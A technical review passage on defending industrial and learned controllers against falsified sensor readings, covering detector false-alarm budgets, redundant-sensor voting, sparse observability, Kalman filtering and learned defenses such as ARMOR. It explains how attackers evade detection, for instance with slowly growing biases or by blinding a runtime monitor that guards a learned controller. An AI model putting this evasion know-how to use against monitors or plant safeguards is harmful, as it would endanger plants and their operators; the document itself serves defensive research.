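Many published detection rates come from simulators and give little indication of the number of false alarms per day. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) chose the false-alarm rate before looking at any results. The study compared 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 53 channels, and on a real liquid-sodium test loop with 143 channels.

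Blakely took recordings of normal operation and added the same seven kinds of disturbance to both. Some were crude, such as sensor drift with dropouts, while others imitated an operator's small set-point changes or replayed old readings. The size of each disturbance depended on the channel's range. The results below come from the second of four severity levels, where values can be far from normal but never leave the channel's permitted range, so a simple limit alarm can't detect them.

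Both processes used one sample every 30 seconds, so a detector that tests every sample with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises about three false alarms a day. The table shows the share of disturbed samples that the best detector in each of three families flagged. The classical family uses standard statistical methods, the neural family predicts or reconstructs readings, and the dependency family looks for broken relationships between channels.

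| Disturbance | Classical: simulator | Classical: plant | Neural: simulator | Neural: plant | Dependency: simulator | Dependency: plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow oscillation | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Operator mimicry | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Physically consistent shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
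| Loss of sensor precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Replayed readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The classical family detected only one fewer disturbance on the real plant than on the simulator, while the other two families lost most of their detections. The classical figures are optimistic, though, because they take the best of four detectors for each disturbance, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which one to trust. The dependency family was at a disadvantage because one of its two detectors could use only 25 of the plant's 143 channels, compared with 25 of the simulator's 53.

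A detector with a low score can still catch an attack. If it flags 10% of samples during an hour-long attack, it produces about 12 flags, compared with an average of 0.12 in a normal hour. But a persistence rule might discard those scattered flags.

An operator may need several kinds of detector because one kind can miss faults that others catch. One classical detector measures how fast each channel changes, so it did no better than chance against a constant offset. It also rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, because noise keeps a healthy sensor's readings changing. Other detectors caught both faults easily, but each extra detector adds its own false alarms. If all 11 checked every sample, they would raise about 32 false alarms a day.

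The detectors' ranking carried over between the two processes better than their scores did, but about 22% of detector pairs still changed order at this false-alarm rate.

The comparison can't show that simulation itself caused the difference, because the two processes also differ in other ways. Blakely set the thresholds on the detectors' training data, so the real false-alarm rate could be higher. Nearly all the labelled segments of the plant's record were steady running, with no start-ups or shutdowns. The disturbances did not adapt to the detectors, and no controller responded to them. All 11 detectors learned from data, so the results provide little evidence about a mass balance derived from physics.

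### Setting a threshold without attack data

An operator can estimate false alarms from records of normal operation but has no attack data for measuring detection. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024). They ran four detectors, each with up to 10,000 random settings, on recordings from three water systems under conventional control. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attack samples detected.

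On the SWaT recording, a simple range check had a median score of 0.80 and a best score of 0.82, so almost any setting worked. TABOR, a more complex detector, had a best score of 0.79 but a median of 0.15. An operator who couldn't tune TABOR on real attacks would probably get a score much closer to 0.15.

Copying settings from another plant didn't help, because the ten best settings from one dataset did no better on the others, on average, than random ones. Training on labelled attacks isn't a practical alternative either, because it takes many examples and few working plants have recorded even one attack. On a gas-pipeline dataset, a classifier detected 98.7% of attack samples after training on 48,000 examples, but only about 44% after training on 5,000.

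Lowering the threshold is not always the right response to a missed attack. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) tests whether the model of normal behaviour is out of date, whether the residuals barely separate attacks from normal operation, or whether the residuals separate them well but the scoring and threshold are poorly chosen. Only the last problem calls for a new threshold.

The actual false-alarm rate can be higher than planned. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors that watch learned robot policies for failures, not attacks. One monitor had a target rate of 5% but reached 7.25% on new tasks with one policy and 7.04% with another. The break-even rates, above which the harm from unnecessary interventions outweighs the monitor's benefit, were only 1.01% and 0.45%. The harms and benefits would differ in a plant, but its operator could calculate a break-even rate in the same way.

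### Telling faults from attacks

Faulty sensors and valves also produce large residuals, so an alarm can correctly flag abnormal readings when there is no attack. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, interviewed 19 plant engineers, security experts and testbed researchers. Eighteen had no method for telling a fault from an attack.

Suspected faults and suspected attacks call for very different responses. For a suspected fault, staff usually schedule maintenance and keep the process running, or switch to spare equipment if the fault is serious. Responding to a suspected attack can shut a plant down for hours. Treating every fault as an attack would therefore be very expensive, but an attacker gains time if staff mistake the attack for a fault.

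If 50 faults and one attack trigger a plant's check in a year, only one of those 51 alarms comes from the attack. Operators who assume a fault will nearly always be right, and an attacker can take advantage of that assumption.

A broken sensor can mislead a learned controller as badly as a falsified one, so the controller needs protection from both. The check can therefore warn against using a reading before anyone knows the cause. Staff still need to know the cause to decide whether to replace a sensor or search the network for an intruder.

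Ahmed and colleagues suggest telling attacks from faults by looking for evidence outside the residual, such as signs in the network traffic that someone has intercepted messages. Changes in several devices at once would also point to an attack. They expect faults to be abrupt and random and attacks to be planned and longer-lasting, but that rule is less reliable because a sensor that loses calibration also drifts slowly, and a patient attacker can imitate that drift.

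## How many independent sensors are needed to outvote falsified ones?

An alarm alerts the operator to a wrong reading, but the controller still needs a correct value. Redundant sensors can supply one if enough of them remain accurate. The number needed depends on *q*, the number of channels the attacker can alter, and on how the sensors relate to one another. Most results are proofs about linear plants. They hold for both conventional and learned controllers if the voting algorithm has access to the commands the controller sent.

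### Sensors that measure the same quantity

If one of two level sensors is falsified, their readings disagree, but the disagreement doesn't show which one is false. With a third sensor, the two true readings agree and outvote the false one. In general, *q* falsified readings can all show the same false value, so outvoting them takes at least *q* + 1 true readings, or 2*q* + 1 sensors in total. Detecting the attack takes only *q* + 1 sensors, since one true reading is enough to cause a disagreement.

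Noisy sensors never agree exactly, so a voter can take the median of their readings. As long as fewer than half the readings are falsified, the median lies between the lowest and highest unfalsified readings. Suppose the true level in a tank is 1.00 m, two sensors read 0.99 m and 1.01 m, and an attacker makes the third read 0.70 m. The median is 0.99 m, so the controller receives a reading that is off by 1 cm instead of the falsified one, which is off by 30 cm.

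The attacker can still bias the median slightly. With three sensors, one very low false reading makes the median equal to the lower of the two true readings. If each sensor has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the median is then 0.56 cm too low on average. With five sensors, two of them falsified in the same way, it is 0.85 cm too low on average. This bias doesn't build up in the median over time, because each vote uses fresh readings.

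Voting also protects a learned policy that is very sensitive to small differences between sensors, like the one in the earlier example. If the policy receives only the median, an attacker can't exploit those differences.

### Interval fusion

The median treats all sensors as equally precise. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) instead represents each reading as an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working. For *n* sensors with at most *f* wrong, the algorithm finds the lowest and highest values that lie in at least *n* − *f* intervals. The true value must lie between them because it is in every correct interval. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) confirmed this with a machine-checked proof.

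Suppose four sensors measure a tank's level and the attacker has falsified sensor D:

| Sensor | Interval |
|---|---|
| A | 0.780–0.820 m |
| B | 0.790–0.840 m |
| C | 0.770–0.810 m |
| D (falsified) | 0.735–0.775 m |

With *n* = 4 and *f* = 1, the algorithm looks for values that lie in at least three of the four intervals. The result runs from 0.79 m to 0.81 m. D's interval lies entirely outside this range, so D must be wrong.

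If the attacker raises D's interval by 5 mm, its upper end reaches 0.780 m, which the intervals of A and C also contain. The result widens to 0.78–0.81 m and touches D's interval, so the algorithm can no longer prove that D is wrong. Rushby warns that a tiny change in one reading can make the result jump like this, which could jolt the actuators. Schmid and Schossmaier's method avoids the jump. For *f* = 1, it takes the second-highest lower end and the second-lowest upper end, which gives 0.78–0.81 m both before and after D moves.

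An attacker can also falsify the precision a sensor reports. With three sensors, one very wide false interval stretches the result over every value that either true sensor allows. Marzullo showed that four sensors, or 3*q* + 1 when *q* are falsified, guarantee a result no wider than some true sensor's interval. If the voter takes each interval's width from the sensor's specification instead of its report, 2*q* + 1 sensors keep the result no wider than the widest specified interval.

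In *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ivanov, Pajic and Lee study an attacker who widens the fused interval to make a safe system look dangerous. On a shared network, an attacker whose falsified sensor transmits last can read all the other measurements first and choose the interval that does the most damage. They recommend that the most precise sensors transmit first. Their experiments used a ground robot and did not involve a learned controller.

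Interval fusion depends on accurate figures for each sensor's error. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles under Sensor Attacks* (2021) proposes a method for vehicles that does not need them but still requires at least 2*q* + 1 sensors.

### Sensors linked by a model

Few plants have three sensors for every quantity. A process model can make up for some of the missing ones, because a sensor reading from one part of the plant often helps estimate conditions in another.

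A plant is **2*q*-sparse observable** if its state can still be determined from the readings over time no matter which 2*q* channels are removed. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi proved in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) that, without noise, an algorithm can recover the exact state despite *q* falsified channels if and only if the plant is 2*q*-sparse observable.

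The condition is necessary because an attacker can otherwise create a tie:

1. Suppose that after the removal of some 2*q* channels, the others give the same readings for two different states, *a* and *b*.
2. The plant is in state *a*, and the attacker controls half of the 2*q* channels. The attacker makes them show what state *b* would produce.
3. The readings now fit two explanations equally well. Either the plant is in state *a* and those *q* channels are false, or it is in state *b* and the other *q* are false.
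4. No algorithm can tell which explanation is right, however much computing power it has.

The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two states could each explain the readings with at most *q* false channels. Setting aside the false channels from both explanations removes at most 2*q* channels, and both states must fit the rest. By the condition, the remaining channels determine the state, so the two states must be the same. The algorithm therefore only has to find the state that requires the fewest false channels.

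Two tanks show how this works. Water flows from an upstream tank to a downstream one, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the deviations of their levels from target. At each step,

*x*₁(*k*+1) = 0.9·*x*₁(*k*)

*x*₂(*k*+1) = 0.1·*x*₁(*k*) + 0.8·*x*₂(*k*).

A downstream sensor reveals both levels. If it reads 5 cm twice in a row, the upstream deviation must be (5 − 0.8 × 5)/0.1 = 10 cm. An upstream sensor reveals only its own level, because nothing flows back. The number of falsified channels that the plant tolerates therefore depends on where the sensors are:

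| Upstream sensors | Downstream sensors | Total | Falsified channels tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

With three sensors upstream and two downstream, an attacker can defeat the vote by altering the readings of one downstream sensor. The attacker adds an offset that shrinks by 20% at each step, as a real deviation would. The two downstream sensors then disagree, and the three upstream sensors can't show which is correct because their readings are consistent with either value.

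Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all linear plants with *p* channels tolerate any number of falsified channels below *p*/2. However, "almost all" refers to plants whose coefficients can take any value. In real plants, many coefficients are exactly zero because no pipe or wire connects the two parts, so the result may not apply to them.

The control loop can change how many sensors are needed. Suppose a local controller adjusts the flow into the upstream tank according to the downstream level. The upstream level then carries information about the downstream one, so the layout with three upstream and two downstream sensors can tolerate two falsified channels instead of none. This could suit a plant where a learned controller supervises a local one, but the local controller must get its readings over links that the attacker can't alter.

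The proof also assumes that the attacker falsifies the same channels throughout the period the algorithm examines. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic when compromising a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. But an attacker who controls a network switch could alter a different channel every second.

### Computing the answer, and coping with noise

The obvious algorithm tries every possible set of falsified channels. With 20 channels and four falsified, there are 4,845 sets, but with 100 channels and ten falsified, there are about 17 trillion. Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* that secure state reconstruction is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP. Even checking whether a plant is sparse observable is hard in general.

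Recovering the state is easier for many plants. A linear plant's behaviour splits into modes, each with a rate of growth or decay. Mao and colleagues proved that an algorithm can recover the state quickly if at least 2*q* + 1 sensors can detect each mode. When no two separate modes share a rate, this condition is equivalent to sparse observability. The hard cases therefore involve repeated rates, which can arise when a plant contains identical units, such as two equal tanks side by side.

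A faster alternative is to minimise the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of falsified channels. For identical sensors read once, this gives the median. Fawzi and colleagues showed that this method never tolerates more falsified channels than the full search, and it may tolerate fewer.

Noise makes the problem harder because true readings no longer fit the model exactly. In *Secure State Estimation* (2015), Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues run a separate Kalman filter for every set of *p* − *q* sensors. They accept a set if its residuals, averaged over a long window, are no larger than normal noise would produce. A set that passes may include a falsified sensor, but only if the falsification does little harm to the estimate. In the long run, the mean squared error is no worse than it would be using the least informative set of *p* − *q* true sensors. No method can guarantee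 better, since an attacker can set *q* channels to zero, making them useless.

The guarantee requires a long window, and a controller may issue many commands before the window ends. Inferring a level through a model can also magnify noise. In the two-tank example, 1 mm of noise in each downstream reading becomes about 13 mm in an upstream level calculated from two readings. In theory, three downstream sensors are enough to outvote one false channel, but a direct upstream sensor would be far more precise.

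### A monitor for a learned controller in a radio network

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, applies sparse observability to a monitor that guards a learned controller for a telecom network. The main simulations use a linear model of six mobile-phone cells in a ring, where the state is the deviation of each cell's load from its target. Six channels carry phone-derived readings that an attacker might falsify, and others carry readings from counters inside the base stations.

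The monitor estimates the state and hands control to a fallback controller when the state leaves a set region. Al-Eryani did not train a learned controller, but the proof allows the controller to behave in any way within its actuator limits, so it covers badly trained and compromised policies as well as good ones.

The main theorem assumes noiseless readings, instant switching and a controller that can push the plant in any direction the monitor can't detect. Under these conditions, a monitor that intervenes only after the state leaves the region keeps the plant safe against *q* falsified channels if and only if the plant is 2*q*-sparse observable.

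With two counters, the ring has eight channels and tolerates one falsified channel. When the attacker falsified two, a monitor that selected the wrong explanation for the readings never intervened, and the simulated load deviation reached 53 times the safe limit. A monitor that intervened if any state consistent with the readings was outside the region kept the plant safe, but it also let the attacker force a switch to the fallback controller.

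The monitor doesn't need to know the whole state if safety depends on only part of it. When safety depended on the load in one cell, or in two opposite cells, the monitor could tolerate two falsified channels instead of one. When safety depended on the total load, it could tolerate three, because errors that cancel between cells don't affect the total. When safety depended on three cells, it could still tolerate only one. In the two-tank plant with three upstream and two downstream sensors, the monitor can tolerate two falsified channels instead of none if only the upstream tank can overflow.

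**Adding trusted channels.** Attackers who control phones can't necessarily alter a counter inside a base station. If the counters are trusted channels, the monitor can tolerate many more falsified ones:

| Counters | Falsified channels tolerated if any channel may be attacked | Falsified channels tolerated if only the six phone channels may be attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
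| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three counters, the number of falsified phone channels the monitor can tolerate rises from two to six. The counters determine the state on their own, so the monitor can ignore all six phone channels instead of outvoting the falsified ones. This result holds only if the counters are trustworthy, and it does not apply if the attacker compromises a base station.

The placement of the counters mattered as much as their number. Two counters in adjacent cells tolerated two falsified channels, while two on opposite sides of the ring tolerated one. Because the ring is symmetric, the cells with opposite counters can stay exactly on target while the two cells on one side are overloaded and the two on the other are equally underloaded. Two adjacent counters would detect that pattern. Al-Eryani warns against treating adjacency as a general rule, because the best placement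 depends on the network.

**Sensitivity to model error.** Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples from the simulated network. The fitted model differed from the true one by only 0.144%, but the number of falsified channels that the network appeared to tolerate rose from one to three, even though the network itself was no safer. The fitted model had lost the ring's exact symmetry, so patterns that were truly invisible appeared very faintly in the model's readings.

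The same thing can happen with the two tanks if a fitted model wrongly includes a tiny flow back to the upstream tank, with a coefficient of 0.0001. The layout with three upstream and two downstream sensors then appears to tolerate two falsified channels instead of none. But a false downstream deviation of 10 cm would imply a deviation of only 0.1 mm upstream, which ordinary noise would hide.

An operator should therefore require a minimum signal strength rather than accept any signal above zero. When Al-Eryani imposed this minimum, the fitted model gave the correct answer of one. The minimum should rise with sensor noise and fall as the operator leaves more room between normal operation and the point where the monitor intervenes.

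Checking whether a plant has enough independent sensors used to be slow, but a method based on the plant's modes took about three minutes for a simulated network with 503 channels. The method loses this speed advantage on plants with many repeated modes.

### When redundancy is only apparent

An attacker can sometimes falsify several sensors at once. If three level sensors send their readings through the same PLC, an attacker who controls that PLC can alter all three readings, and the voter will accept the false value. The protection from redundancy therefore depends on how many separate compromises the attacker needs.

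Sensors on separate cables may still connect to the same input module, network switch or server. Sensors of the same model run the same software, so a method that compromises one will probably work on the others. All the sensors also depend on the same voter.

If a technician calibrates three sensors against the same faulty reference, the sensors will agree on the wrong value. An attacker who can change a central calibration file could cause the same error.

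Sensors that rely on the same physical principle can all make the same error. Elmenreich (2008) gives the example of infrared distance sensors exposed to ambient light. Similarly, level sensors that work by measuring pressure will all be wrong if the liquid's density changes.

Shared causes can make it much more likely that a majority of sensor channels are false at once. Suppose each of three channels has a 1% chance of being false. If the channels are independent, the chance that at least two are false is about 0.03%. If a tenth of that 1% comes from a cause that affects all three at once, the chance rises to about 0.12%. This calculation suits accidental faults better than attacks, because an attacker will look for the shared component.

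Several checks can also share the same false data. Al-Eryani simulated five software agents that judged one another by whether their reports agreed. The system caught an agent that was simply wrong, but when the attacker falsified the readings that the agents relied on, their reports still agreed while the network left its safe region. Adding more learned models to check a learned controller adds little protection if they all use the same channels.

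Sensors that use different physical principles are less likely to share an error. Marzullo suggests, for example, calculating a vessel's temperature from a pressure gauge and the gas law. Liquid level could be estimated separately from an ultrasonic sensor, a pressure sensor, and a balance of inflow and outflow. At least one reading should also reach the voter by a separate route.

### Which channels to protect, and what extra sensors cost

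Anand and colleagues measure security by the smallest number of components an attacker must compromise. Protecting a channel helps only if it increases that number or limits the damage. In the two-tank plant, one trusted downstream sensor is enough to determine both levels, but a trusted upstream sensor does not help resolve conflicting readings of the downstream level.

When all the sensors measure the same quantity, Ivanov and colleagues recommend protecting the most precise ones first. They proved that, in the worst case, an attacker gains nothing by compromising the least precise sensors but can do the greatest possible damage by compromising the most precise. When a model links the sensors, the trusted ones must together be able to detect every pattern that matters for safety. Finding the smallest such set is a hard combinatorial problem, but Al-Eryani's simple method of adding one sensor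 at a time found it in all five cases tested.

*Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) shows that authenticating short runs of readings at regular intervals, rather than every reading, can prevent a stealthy attacker from causing an unlimited estimation error. In the earlier tank example, where the estimate drifted by 0.1 mm a second, authenticated readings every 10 minutes would expose the error by the time it reached about 6 cm. However, authentication doesn't help against an attacker who physically falsifies the reading at the sensor.

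Extra sensors soon become expensive. A plant that measures 25 quantities with one sensor each would need 50 more sensors to have three per quantity, and 100 more to have five. Each must be installed, powered, calibrated and maintained. Using different types adds to the work, and Elmenreich notes that engineers often prefer identical sensors because they are easier to compare, diagnose and maintain.

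Ordinary faults also reduce redundancy. If one of three sensors is out for repair, the remaining two can detect a falsified reading but can't outvote it. To tolerate one attack during one fault, the plant needs four sensors for that quantity if the operator knows which sensor is faulty, and five if not. An operator with a limited budget may therefore do better to install one trusted channel on a separate path than several more sensors on the same network.

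## Does it help to give the controller filtered state estimates instead of raw readings?

A state estimator can work with one sensor for each quantity, whereas voting needs several. Giving the controller the estimate greatly weakens a brief perturbation, but a steady one can still get through after a delay. Most experiments with learned controllers used robots or video games, and few tested an attacker who had adapted to the filter.

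### Predicting and correcting

The best-known estimator is the Kalman filter, which suits plants that behave roughly linearly and have Gaussian noise. It repeats two steps, which the earlier estimator formula merged into one line. First it predicts the state from the last estimate and the last command:

*x̂*⁻ₖ = *A*·*x̂*ₖ₋₁ + *B*·*u*ₖ₋₁

*P*⁻ₖ = *A*·*P*ₖ₋₁·*A*ᵀ + *Q*.

Then it corrects the prediction with the new reading:

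*L*ₖ = *P*⁻ₖ*C*ᵀ(*C*·*P*⁻ₖ·*C*ᵀ + *R*)⁻¹

*x̂*ₖ = *x̂*⁻ₖ + *L*ₖ(*y*ₖ − *C*·*x̂*⁻ₖ)

*P*ₖ = (*I* − *L*ₖ*C*)*P*⁻ₖ.

The minus sign marks values from before the correction. *P* is the variance of the estimate's error, *R* is the variance of the sensor noise, and *Q* is the process noise variance, which measures how far the plant deviates from the model in one step. *I* is the identity matrix. The gain *L* is large when the prediction is uncertain and small when the sensor is noisy. For nonlinear plants, engineers use the extended Kalman filter, which recalculates *A* and *C* around the current estimate at every step.

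### A spike and a steady bias

Suppose a tank's level normally changes very little, so the model predicts that it will stay where it is (*A* = *C* = 1, with no command). The process noise variance is 0.01 cm² and the measurement noise variance is 1 cm². The predicted variance settles where

*P*⁻ = *P*⁻/(*P*⁻ + 1) + 0.01,

which gives *P*⁻ ≈ 0.105 and a steady gain of 0.105/1.105 ≈ 0.095. In normal running, the estimate has a typical error of 0.31 cm, compared with 1 cm for a raw reading.

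If an attacker adds 10 cm to a single reading, the estimate moves by only 0.95 cm, and the error then shrinks by 9.5% with each true reading. With a constant bias *b*, the error builds up because every false reading pushes the estimate the same way. After *n* samples, the error is *b*·[1 − (1 − *L*)ⁿ]. It reaches half of *b* in about 7 samples and 90% in about 23.

The table shows what happens with a bias of 3 cm, leaving noise aside.

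| Sample | Shift in the residual | Error in the estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 cm | 0.3 cm |
| 7 | 1.6 cm | 1.5 cm |
| 23 | 0.3 cm | 2.7 cm |
| 50 | 0.02 cm | 3.0 cm |

The residual shrinks as the filter absorbs the bias. A stateless test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate has a 33% chance of raising an alarm on the first sample, 4% on the seventh and less than 0.2% on the 23rd. The chance of at least one alarm in the first 20 samples is about 73%, so a sudden bias of this size is risky for the attacker.

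A gradual bias is harder to detect. If the attacker raises the bias by 0.05 cm per sample, the shift in the residual never exceeds 0.53 cm, about half the residual's normal scatter, but after 200 samples the estimate is off by 9.5 cm. A CUSUM test on the filter's residuals has a better chance of catching this.

The filter absorbs the whole bias because its model allows the level to stay at any value. Physics can help when the plant has a natural resting point. Suppose a vessel's temperature moves 10% of the way back to its resting point at each step, with the same noise variances. The filter's gain then falls to 0.043, the estimate absorbs only 31% of a constant bias, and the residual stays shifted by 72% of the bias for as long as the attack lasts.

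Adding sensors helps less with a Kalman filter than with a median vote. The filter takes a weighted average, so with three equally precise level sensors, a third of any bias on one of them eventually reaches the estimate. An attacker can compensate by tripling the bias. A median vote doesn't have this weakness, so an operator with three sensors should take the median first and then filter it.

### Lag and model error

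The designer can make the filter more resistant by telling it that the plant is more predictable, which lowers the gain. In the tank example, with the measurement noise variance fixed at 1, the choices look like this:

| Process noise variance | Gain | Samples until half of a constant bias gets through | Samples by which the estimate trails a steady change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.6 |
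| 0.01 | 0.095 | 7 | 9.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 70 | 100 |

With the lowest gain and one reading a second, the controller would act on the level from 100 seconds earlier. That delay may be tolerable in a large reservoir but not in a grid that needs a response within seconds. Including the controller's commands in the model removes most of the lag, because the predicted level then rises as soon as the inlet opens.

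A filtered estimate depends on the model being right. If the inlet valve sticks shut while the model still adds 0.05 cm per sample, the estimate settles about 0.5 cm too high with a gain of 0.095 and 5 cm too high with a gain of 0.01. A lower gain therefore protects against false readings but causes larger errors when the model is wrong. The controller can make the effects of a wrong model worse. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* describes a classic result that the standard optimal controller built on a Kalman filter can be arbitrarily fragile to small changes in the plant's dynamics.

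Two other designs change the gain when a reading looks wrong. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses both as baselines for a conventional controller that balances a pole on a cart. The first, an outlier-robust filter, multiplies the gain by a weight, which in the usual design falls as the residual grows. This blocks large spikes but does little against a slow ramp, whose residuals look normal. The second ignores all sensors after a CUSUM alarm and relies on prediction alone. In the tank example, the prediction's variance then grows by 0.01 cm² per sample, so after about 90 samples it is no more precise than one true reading.

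### Accuracy against resistance

The Kalman filter minimises the average squared error when nobody is attacking. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, instead minimised the average error after an attacker had added the worst possible perturbation of total size *ε*, where the total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a single estimated quantity, the perturbation increases the mean squared error by exactly

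2*ε*·‖*w*‖·E|*e*| + *ε*²·‖*w*‖².

Here *w* is the list of weights that the estimator gives to past readings, ‖*w*‖ is its Euclidean length, and E|*e*| is the average size of the error without an attack. Smaller weights mean less damage. For the tank with *ε* = 1 cm, the formula predicts that the root-mean-square error rises from 0.3 to 0.5 cm with the filter and from 1 to 1.9 cm with raw readings. However, this budget does not cover a patient attacker, because a 3 cm bias held for 23 samples has a total size of 14 cm.

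The robust estimator did better than the Kalman filter in a simulation with slowly oscillating sensor drift, but worse in normal operation. A small neural network trained for the same job had roughly the same trade-off as the linear estimator.

The trade-off was most severe when the readings revealed little about part of the state. In the two-tank example from the previous section, an estimator with only a downstream sensor must calculate the upstream level from two successive readings. An attacker who lowers the first reading by 1 mm and raises the second by 1 mm shifts the calculated level by 18 mm. A filter can reduce that sensitivity only by relying more on its model.

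The team calculated the worst perturbation separately for each estimator, so these results cover an attacker who adapts to the estimator. But no controller acted on the estimates. The follow-up study found that in a full control loop, poor observability and poor controllability worsen the trade-off.

### Should the policy train on estimates?

An operator can put a filter in front of a trained policy without retraining it. However, a policy trained on exact states may perform poorly with the filter, because its training inputs did not include the filter's lag or its particular errors. A policy trained on filtered estimates can learn to act earlier to compensate for the lag, but it may need retraining whenever someone retunes the filter.

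Sun and Zheng (2024) compared filtered state estimates with raw readings in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. Their method keeps a belief, which is a set of states the plant could actually be in. The set includes only states that the plant could have reached from the previous set and that lie within the attacker's maximum perturbation of the current reading.

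Suppose an attacker can shift each reading by at most 3 cm, and a tank's level can change by at most 0.05 cm per sample. A reading of 80 cm puts the true level between 77 and 83 cm. If the next reading is 84 cm, that reading alone puts the level between 81 and 87 cm, but the level can't have risen above 83.05 cm, so it must be between 81 and 83.05 cm. An attacker therefore reveals information about the true level by changing the perturbation, but not by holding it constant.

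The policy then chooses the action with the best worst-case value over the belief, in training and in use. Sun and Zheng approximate the belief with a neural network for large problems and with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in small steps, for images. The table shows average scores under attack over ten episodes in a simple navigation task and in the video game Pong.

| Policy | Navigation | Pong |
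|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, raw input | −53 | −21 |
| Ordinary policy, estimates added only in use | 46 | 18.8 |
| Policy trained with beliefs and worst-case choice | 176 | 19.3 |

In Pong, adding state estimates to an already trained policy was enough, and training on beliefs brought almost no further gain. In the navigation task, the policy trained on beliefs did much better, but it also chose its actions differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the training. The navigation score of the policy with estimates added after training also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 134.

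### Passing on the estimate's uncertainty

In an ordinary Kalman filter, the variance *P* carries no information about an attack, so giving it to the policy as well won't make the policy more cautious when an attack makes the estimate unreliable. Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* that the variance doesn't depend on the readings and can be calculated in advance. In the tank example, it stays at 0.095 cm² while the estimate absorbs the 3 cm bias.

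The uncertainty in the state estimate is useful only if it responds to the residuals or to disagreement between sensors. But that gives attackers another input to manipulate. An attacker who makes the estimate look unreliable could keep the policy permanently cautious, which might mean running the plant at reduced output.

### ARMOR: a learned encoder for drones

The most direct comparison of raw and processed readings comes from a simulated quadcopter. Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, trained the policy on the output of an encoder, a neural network that compresses the drone's readings into 20 numbers with a mean and a variance for each. Training had two stages:

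1. A "teacher" encoder received the readings together with facts available only in a simulator, including which sensor was under attack, the size of the bias and how long it lasted. The policy learned to fly from this encoder's output.
2. A "student" encoder learned to imitate the teacher from the last 200 time steps of sensor data alone. In flight, the policy used the student.

With ARMOR, the drone completed 87% of its missions under GPS attack and 83% under gyroscope attack, and it never crashed. An otherwise identical policy that received the raw state crashed in every test under both attacks. Results for attacks on three other sensors were similar. Without an attack, the two policies earned about the same reward.

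The encoder probably doesn't explain all of ARMOR's advantage over the raw-input policy, because that policy appears to have trained only in attack-free flight, while ARMOR's training included attacks. Another policy with adversarial training but no encoder completed 83% of missions on average, only about five percentage points fewer than ARMOR.

The encoder's advantage was clearer in harder tests. When GPS bias grew slowly, ARMOR completed 81% of missions, compared with 63% for the adversarially trained policy. When both had trained only on GPS attacks and then faced a gyroscope attack, ARMOR completed 60% and the other policy completed none. ARMOR's success rate fell to 50% when the accelerometer was also attacked.

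All these attacks followed preset patterns such as ramps, steps and oscillations. Nobody searched for a new attack once the encoder was in place, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who can study it. Dash and colleagues also didn't test the encoder without its variance output, so we don't know how much passing on uncertainty helps.

### Detecting and denoising

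In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) left the policy unchanged and put two neural networks in front of it. The first reproduces recent readings and flags those it reproduces badly. The second replaces a flagged reading with its estimate of the true one.

In tests of ten learned policies on five simulated robots, replacing flagged readings with estimates raised a hopping robot's score under one attack from 267 to 2,814. Without an attack, the defended policies kept 91% to 100% of their reward, even though the worst detector wrongly flagged about 5% of normal readings. At one reading a second, that would be over 4,000 false flags a day, which would make the detector useless as an alarm. Here, each false flag only replaces a true reading with a close estimate, so a filter can use a much lower threshold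 than an alarm can.

Xiong and colleagues then tested attacks adapted to the defence, which targeted the policy and denoiser together and were designed to avoid triggering the detector. In the worst of 40 cases, the defended policy's reward fell by a further 28%.

That is encouraging, but in 23 of the 40 cases the reward rose under the adaptive attack, once by 63%. An attacker who knows about the defence can always reuse the old attack, so a thorough search should find one at least as damaging. The searches evidently missed stronger attacks, so 28% is better read as a minimum.

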